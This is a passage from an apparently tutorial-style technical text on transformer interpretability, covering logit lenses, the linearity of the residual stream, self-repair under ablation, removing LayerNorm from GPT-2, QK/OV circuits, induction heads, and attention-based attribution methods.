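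where $c_i$ is what component $i$ added to the stream. Each term in the sum is the direct effect of one component, and researchers call this method direct logit attribution. For example, let three components write $(2, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 2)$, with $w_t = (1, 0.5)$ and $\sigma = 1$. Their direct effects are 2.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to the logit of 4.

The method needs only one run of the model, but it leaves out any effect a component has through later layers. A head that finds the subject of a sentence for a later head to use could have a direct effect of zero and still be essential.

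### Decoding the stream before the last layer

The same final step can be applied to the stream at an earlier layer. This is the logit lens, a technique from 2020:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix whose rows are the vectors $w_t$. It gives a score for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. On GPT-2 these scores move fairly steadily towards the final prediction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and climb to first place by the last layer.

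Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens effectively sets the contributions of all later layers to zero. This is a poor approximation if those layers add something on every input. For example, if they always raise a certain token's logit by 2, the lens will underestimate that logit by 2 at every earlier layer. The lens also relies on all layers using the same coordinates, but in practice the representation drifts from layer to layer.

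These errors can be large. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average probability for each token with the model's own average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ by 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times its size. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

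Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix and a learned constant:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The constant $b_\ell$ stands in for what later layers add on average, and $A_\ell$ corrects for the drift in coordinates. The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction rather than the correct next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most affected the lens's output, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

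But a lens trained to match the model's final answer may produce that answer before the model has computed it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two lenses on image tokens in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens gave interpretable readings more often in only one combination, by 1.8 percentage points, and less often in the other three.

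A newer method replaces the later layers with their average linear effect. This is the Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). Its matrix is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

the derivative of the final stream with respect to the current one, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions. Suppose a later layer adds $\text{ReLU}(z - 1.2)$ to a stream that holds the single number $z$. The true derivative is 1 when that neuron is off and 2 when it is on. If it is on for a quarter of inputs, the lens uses 1.25 for all of them, just as cumulant propagation replaces a neuron's on-off state with its probability of being on.

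The Jacobian lens can pick up concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done", though those from roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise. However, *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. Barez and colleagues also stress that successful decoding only establishes that the information is in the residual stream. Finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

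### Is the residual stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. He agrees that it is a sum of the layers' outputs, but argues that this doesn't help predict the effect of changing the stream, because every later layer responds nonlinearly to the change.

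Suppose that two earlier components contribute 1 and 0.5 to $z$, the input to the layer that adds $\text{ReLU}(z - 1.2)$. With either component alone, $z$ is at most 1 and the layer adds nothing. With both, $z = 1.5$, the layer adds 0.3, and the output is 1.8. Direct attribution credits the two components and the layer with 1, 0.5 and 0.3, which correctly sum to the output. But removing the component that contributed 0.5 lowers the output by 0.8, because the layer's 0.3 disappears too.

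Steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour, has the same problem. Adding 0.5 to the toy stream raises the output by 0.5 if $z$ was 0.5, by 0.8 if it was 1, and by 1 if it was 2.

Hewitt adds that this kind of linearity does not depend on residual connections. In a network without them, the last activation is also a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last layer and 0 on all the others, so every network would count as "deeply linear" by this standard.

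The algebra is right, but the sum is more useful for a transformer than for a plain network. In the plain network, it shows only that the last layer produced the output. In a transformer, it has many non-zero terms, which can differ between prompts in informative ways. Hewitt's objection is strongest when people use the sum to justify something it doesn't support, such as reading an intermediate state as a prediction or expecting an added vector to have a constant effect.

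He also rejects the argument that each layer at least reads the stream linearly. Starting with a matrix multiplication doesn't make an MLP layer any more linear, and if that matrix has full rank, the layer can respond to any direction in the stream. His objection is fair for a whole MLP layer, but individual heads read far fewer dimensions. Leaving normalisation aside, if the virtual weights between two heads are zero, the later head can't respond directly to the earlier one, whatever non-linear steps follow.

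The usual reply is that additive interventions often work. Hewitt agrees and suggests that residual connections may help by making it easier for training to find functions in which additions carry through to the output. But he thinks we have to judge each method by its results, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will work.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides some evidence on when responses are close to linear. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu studied four language models judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to the values they take on the matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of the 81,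 the contribution changed roughly linearly. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the settings in between reasonably well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. When the core neurons were pushed past the values from the opposite statement, the responses levelled off.

A straight line can be a good approximation within the range of activations that occur naturally. A large layer has many neurons with different thresholds, which could smooth the sharp corner of a single ReLU into a gentle curve. But the results come from one task, and the intermediate settings are also consistent with other smooth curves. Steering often uses vectors strong enough to push activations outside the natural range, where the results give no reason to expect a linear response.

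*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a transformer exactly linear for a single input by holding the activation gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they take on that input. The resulting matrix is similar to the one that describes a ReLU network for a single on-off pattern, and it has the same limitation that the next input needs a different matrix.

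### Self-repair

Ablation depends on later layers too, and they sometimes make up for what a researcher has removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3 .$$

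McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this while comparing direct effects with ablation in a seven-billion-parameter model. They used prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, ablation had a smaller effect than the layer's direct effect, even though it removes the layer's direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 on the predicted token. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so it hadn't learned to compensate by being trained with missing units.

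Rushing and Nanda extended this to individual heads and to ordinary text, including a million tokens for one model. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, a method called resample ablation. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but how much it compensated varied greatly from token to token, and the logit sometimes rose after the ablation.

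One mechanism they found is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one reads this and subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher removes the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The network appears to have repaired 0.7 of the damage, but the later component has only stopped cancelling the earlier one. In Llama-7B, the last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet the neuron that did the most repair made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons that do the most repair change from prompt to prompt.

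A second possibility is that some heads act as a true backup. Some heads in GPT-2 small copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and certain later heads begin to copy it when researchers ablate the first group. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream carries a signal that a name is needed, and that the first heads to respond also remove this signal, so it remains for the later heads if the first ones are missing. The later heads did start copying names when Rushing and Nanda fed them the stream from before the first group. Residual connections make this kind of backup easy to build because information stays in the stream until some layer removes it, whereas a plain network loses whatever one layer fails to pass on. Rushing and Nanda limit the scope of this explanation, since heads that perform basic jobs, such as looking at the previous token, don't seem to be repaired.

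Ablation alone can't easily distinguish the two mechanisms, because it only compares a component's full presence with its absence, and either a backup switching on or an opposing component weakening would reduce the loss. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. Of the 68 directions with a clear response, 52 opposed the core neurons' signal even in the intact model, and their opposition shrank in proportion as the signal did. Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights and argue that apparent self-repair is their normal behaviour. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name-copying task followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

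That is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence that every case of self-repair works this way. The 81 directions weren't a random sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. The weights also partly predict which components will respond, which may be a more general finding. The better a later direction's input weights lined up with what the core neurons write, the stronger its response tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment is effectively a virtual weight, so the linear reading of the stream has some predictive value, though it doesn't give the sign of the response.

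Self-repair also makes it harder to intervene on attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". They had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's attention heads to stop it from answering "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that unaltered heads were compensating, but left a closer study for later.

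Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about partial repair when finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and even a very inaccurate estimate will often tell them apart. Complete repair is a bigger problem because it can hide a component's effect entirely. Suppose that head A adds 0.5 to a logit, and that head B adds 0.5 only when A is missing. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the logit by 0.5. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such cases by removing a known set of components and then measuring which others have become more important. It can only find backups for components that someone has already identified.

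### What normalisation does to the sum

Some self-repair occurs even when there is no later layer to do it. The cause is normalisation. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon} .$$

Here $H$ is the width of the stream, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned lists of numbers, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, leaves out $\mu$ and $\beta$ and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

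Most of this formula is harmless. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix, and the learned parameters can be absorbed into the next layer's weights $W$. Writing $u$ for the vector after division,

$$W(\gamma \odot u + \beta) = \big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)u + W\beta ,$$

which is a new weight matrix and a new bias. The division by $\sigma$ can't be absorbed, because $\sigma$ is different for every input. Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, uses a constant there once training is over, so it disappears into the weights completely.

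The division in normalisation connects otherwise unrelated components. Suppose one component writes $(3, 0)$ and another writes $(0, 4)$, and RMSNorm acts on their sum, $(3, 4)$. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(9 + 16)/2} \approx 3.54$. If token A's vector is $(1, 0)$, its logit is $3/3.54 \approx 0.85$. The second component writes nothing in that direction, so direct logit attribution gives it an effect of zero. But removing it lowers the root mean square to 2.12 and raises A's logit to 1.41, so its actual direct effect is −0.57.

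Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the denominator, treating $\sigma$ as a constant equal to its value in the original run. McGrath and colleagues did so, and it makes every layer's direct effect on the logits linear. The parts then add up exactly to the true output for that run. This shows how the stream's contents add up to the logit, but we have to remove the component to find out what the output would have been without it.

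Rushing and Nanda worked out what this does to an ablation in the last layer. If $S$ and $S'$ are the denominators before and after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and normalisation scales up what remains of every logit. If a logit is 15, the head's direct effect on it is 0.5 and the ratio is only 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ rather than $-0.5$, so normalisation alone makes up for more than half of the loss.

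They checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda consider this only a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response they measured to normalisation, but they studied the contributions of selected directions to a true-or-false verdict, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the denominator while ablating.

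### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

A more drastic solution is to remove the division. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ in GPT-2 small with a fixed average. Unlike freezing $\sigma$ at its value from each run, using a single constant for all inputs changes the output, and doing this in every layer at once broke the model beyond recovery. Replacing one LayerNorm at a time and training briefly after each step worked. The first position in a text needed a separate constant for most of the process, because the residual stream is much larger there.

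Removing LayerNorm this way took about 500 million tokens of training and two hours on one GPU. The resulting model's loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On The Pile, another collection, the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. That drop in performance is acceptable in a model meant for research, though it would matter to a company selling one.

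Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a training penalty that keeps the size of the stream similar across positions. The losses on OpenWebText were:

| GPT-2 model | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | Extra training, LayerNorm removed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
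| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer training didn't close the gap. The XL model also failed badly on the unfiltered Pile, where its average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original. A handful of texts caused this, probably because the model assigned extremely high probability to wrong predictions. Its typical loss was close to normal. After Baroni and colleagues filtered out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the gap fell to 0.025.

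Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small made direct logit attribution exact, because without the division the formulas for the estimate and the true direct effect are identical. In the original model, the estimates for attention heads differed from the true direct effects by 49 per cent of the average size of those effects. This second result is the informative one, because it measures the error of the usual approximation in an ordinary model.

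Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate. This method estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. It multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the output at the starting point, which takes much less compute than rerunning the model for every activation. Researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing many of its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts at the points where it was known to work badly, and the errors were about the same with and without LayerNorm. The toy layer that adds $\text{ReLU}(z - 1.2)$ to its input $z$ suggests why, since the method makes an error there without any normalisation. At $z = 1$ the slope is 1, so the method predicts that raising $z$ by 0.5 will raise the output by 0.5, but the true increase is 0.8.

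Heimersheim took the small loss as a sign that the division plays no important role in the model, and that freezing it probably doesn't hide much. But Baroni and colleagues found that it does at least one useful thing, since all their models without LayerNorm were overconfident. Replacing any of three neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium with its average value increased the loss in the original model, but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

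These "confidence neurons" have large output weights but raise or lower all logits about equally. They work like the component that wrote $(0, 4)$ in the earlier example. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Adding that component lowers the first token's probability from 94 to 85 per cent. The component favours neither token and has this effect only by increasing the denominator, so direct logit attribution with a frozen denominator would show no effect from it.

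Models without LayerNorm are therefore easier to analyse partly because they no longer do everything the originals did. Nobody knows yet how well explanations of one kind of model apply to the other. The largest model in the experiments was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. Both teams found that removing the LayerNorm layers too quickly could ruin the model. For larger models, researchers still mostly freeze LayerNorm's denominator and accept the error.

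## Attention

Freezing LayerNorm's denominator at its value from one run makes normalisation linear. Researchers do something similar with attention by recording the weights that a head gives to each position and holding them fixed. They can then easily work out what the head moved from one position to another, but it is much harder to work out why the head attended to those positions.

### The QK and OV circuits

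A head works on the residual stream vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$, one for each position in the text. From each vector it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The score between position $i$ and a position $j$ at or before it is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the head's width $d$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

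$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Substituting the definitions of the queries, keys and values gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

A head's query, key, value and output matrices affect its output only through two products, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The QK circuit takes the vectors at two positions and returns an attention score. The OV circuit takes the vector at one position and returns what the head would output if it gave that position all its attention. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys according to their position, which in effect gives the head a different QK matrix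 for each distance between two tokens.

An attention head is a linear map when its attention pattern is fixed. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 to two positions, and its OV circuit turns the vectors there into 1 and 5 (single numbers, for simplicity). The output is $0.88 \times 1 + 0.12 \times 5 = 1.48$. If we keep the weights and double both vectors, the output doubles to 2.96. In a transformer with only attention layers and no normalisation, freezing every pattern makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

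A fully connected layer has no counterpart to the attention pattern, because its weights don't change with the input. If a fully connected network read ten-word sentences, the weight between the third word and a given neuron would be the same for every sentence, whereas an attention head computes new weights between positions for each text. Freezing a ReLU layer's on-off pattern does make the layer linear for a given input, as freezing the attention pattern does for a head. But a neuron's row of $W_1$ determines both whether the neuron is on and what value it passes on, while a head has separate matrices for where it attends and what it copies. Researchers can therefore study these separately.

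The softmax makes positions compete, which neurons in the same layer don't do. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^0}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.12 .$$

If a third position also has a score of 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The first position loses almost half its weight, although its vector, the query and the score between them are unchanged. Adding the same number to every score, however, doesn't change the weights. A score of 2 can therefore correspond to almost any weight, depending on the other scores.

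### Transformers with only attention

Elhage and colleagues used this split in 2021 to analyse transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. With a single layer, the vectors that enter a head are just token embeddings, so one can multiply the weights out into two tables indexed by tokens. If $W_E$ holds the token embeddings and $W_U$ converts the stream to logits, the tables are

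$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{OV} W_E .$$

The QK table gives a score for every pair of tokens. The OV table gives the effect of each attended token on the logit of each possible next token. Together they describe three-token patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the probability of "mind".

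The tables also explain some of the model's mistakes. To predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a head can attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. But this also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the OV circuit has no access to the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors.

Most heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model mainly copied tokens. Copying tends to give a head's OV table positive eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads. The researchers acknowledge that the measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

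With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to how one understands a giant linear regression, where every number has a known meaning but there are too many to keep in mind. Another problem is that a large entry in the QK table has little effect if another position scores higher.

Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers partly because they had had limited success with them, and partly because attention was new to researchers who had previously reverse-engineered image models and was simpler to study alone. Researchers can't multiply out an MLP layer into tables like these, so they have to find out what its individual neurons represent. Elhage and colleagues found this hard except for neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar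 meanings. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so researchers can understand less than a third of the parameters by studying attention alone.

### How an induction head works

With two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first have written. The main use that Elhage and colleagues found for this was the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head predicts "Sally" in four steps:

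1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" attends to "Aunt", the token before it, and writes a record of "Aunt" into the stream at "Sally".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, which is the second "Aunt".
3. The key at "Sally" now contains the record of "Aunt". The QK circuit gives matching tokens a high score, so the head attends to "Sally".
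4. The OV circuit copies "Sally" to the current position and raises its logit as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of a later head's keys. A head can also contribute to a later head's queries or values. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the first position in the text and does nothing useful.

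"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens, although knowing which words usually follow each other could not have helped. The weights also supported it. Matching and copying should both give positive eigenvalues, and all of the model's induction heads had strongly positive ones in both circuits. A software bug affected the original diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the four steps above are the simplest form of the mechanism.

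Induction heads are common in other models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small models it examined, with scores from 0.87 to 0.98 on a test where a random head would score about 0.01. Removing the strongest one from Pythia-70M lowered a measure of copying from context by 1.41, but removing the MLP layer in the same block lowered it by 2.16. This shows that the copying depends on more than the attention circuit, but it isn't evidence that the MLP layer does the copying, because a whole layer does much more than one head.

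Induction heads also seem to matter more for some uses of context than for others. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores hurt models' ability to recall items in order more than removing random heads did. Learning a task from a few examples relies more on function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task being demonstrated. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares three models, and in all of them, removing these heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads did.

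### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

Researchers used attention weights as explanations well before this work on circuits. They usually coloured the words of a text by their weights and took the brightest ones as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this was justified, but none of their models was a transformer. In the main experiments, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM read the text in both directions, and one attention layer combined its states into a single vector for the final prediction.

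The first test was whether the attention weights agreed with other measures of a word's importance, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the weights had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

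Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01, and frequently found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while another set highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

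Shuffling the attention weights changes the output little when the attended positions hold similar information. If two positions both hold the vector $v$, the output is $0.88v + 0.12v = v$, and any other weights that sum to 1 would also give $v$. A recurrent network can easily make positions similar, because it spreads information from each word across many of them.

A control experiment by Jain and Wallace points to the same cause. When they replaced the recurrent network with a fully connected layer that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports posts. So attention weights were a better guide to the importance of words when each position contained information about only one word. In a transformer, each position contains information about only one word until the first attention layer.

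Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not the conclusions they drew from changing the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

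Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with four tests in "Attention is not not Explanation." The first gave every position the same attention weight, which lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on one set of news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both news datasets because a model that performs almost as well without learned attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. Next, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes in a medical dataset, the weights varied a good deal between runs, which made Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

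For the third test, they gave the weights from a trained BiLSTM to a simple fully connected network that saw each word on its own. For the fourth, they trained a complete adversarial model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, and then tried those weights in the simple network too. The F1 scores of the simple network were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
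| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversarial weights were much worse on three of the tasks. But the adversarial models themselves predicted about as well as the originals, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who wants attention weights to give the one true explanation of a prediction.

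Elhage and colleagues think attention patterns in an attention-only transformer can safely be read at face value when heads act alone, but are misleading when heads compose. For example, an induction head's pattern correctly shows that the model copied "Sally", but the head attended to "Sally" because the preceding word was "Aunt", and the pattern may give "Aunt" no weight. Finding that reason requires breaking the attention score into its components.

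### Explaining a score by pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues described a method for doing this, called QK attribution. It uses sparse autoencoders to write the streams at the two positions as sums of features:

$$x_i = \sum_p a_p u_p + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_r b_r u_r + e_j .$$

Here $u_p$ and $u_r$ are feature directions, $a_p$ and $b_r$ are their strengths, and the terms $e_i$ and $e_j$ hold the autoencoder's bias and whatever it failed to reconstruct. Substituting both sums into the score gives

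$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \Big( \sum_{p, r} a_p b_r\, u_p^\top W_{QK} u_r + \text{terms with } e_i \text{ or } e_j \Big).$$

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. Suppose the query position has one active feature, of strength 2, and the key position has two, of strengths 1.5 and 1. If the QK circuit connects these pairs with strengths 1 and −0.5 after division by $\sqrt{d}$, the contributions are 3 and −1, and the score is 2. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion and points out that the factor $u_p^\top W_{QK} u_r$ depends only on the weights. One can therefore list which features a head connects before running it on any text, although the feature strengths on a given text determine which connections matter there.

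Kamath and colleagues developed the method to fill a gap in attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other on a single prompt. These graphs had treated attention patterns as fixed. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph showed that the model output "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally", but not why it had attended there. Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributed to this connection, then broke down the scores of the heads that contributed most.

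Two kinds of interaction drove those scores, one favouring names in general and the other names of aunts and uncles. To test the second, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the QK circuits of the selected heads used them. This did not change the information that the heads could copy. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers had to alter many heads at once, probably because of self-repair.

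Kamath and colleagues also looked at how information about "Aunt" had reached "Sally". The heads responsible matched "first name" features on the query side with "title before a name" features on the key side. The overall mechanism is the same as the one described in 2021, but the first head's scores in this model depended on meaning as well as, presumably, position. They left the role of position for later work.

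In a similar text, "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", there were two main interactions: "Mary" matched "token after Mary", and "name of aunt or uncle" matched itself, while the mixed pairs made no strong contribution. A table with two independent matches has rank at least 2, so no single pair of directions can account for the head's behaviour. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic simplification, because several other interactions also contributed.

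In the multiple-choice case, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The relevant heads generally tended to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the query position had features indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed, which supports this account. They couldn't fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because much of the input to the "correct answer" features came from parts of the activations that the autoencoders hadn't captured.

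Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for another plausible explanation, that the model recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question. The same heads helped the model check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

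These explain scores well, but a head's output depends on its attention weights. In the numerical example, adding a third position cuts the weight from 0.88 to 0.47, but the score is still 2, the sum of 3 and −1. QK attribution gives the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but a person has to look through them to find the competing positions that matter. Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to do this.

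Tokens often compete for attention, even in a small model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features in the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads with rules such as "active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier". About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. For more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also found a distractor, a token that draws attention away and weakens the feature. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but the word "twitter" elsewhere in the text suppresses it. When they added one to four copies of a distractor to texts that matched a rule, the feature became weaker with more copies. A list of texts that strongly activate a feature is unlikely to reveal its distractors, because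 it leaves out the texts in which they suppress the feature.

### What heads do on ordinary text

An attention head may do one thing on a chosen prompt and something else on other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that displays a head's attention patterns over a large collection of texts and calculates QK attributions on request. The paper used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lin and Chanin later made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, June 2026).

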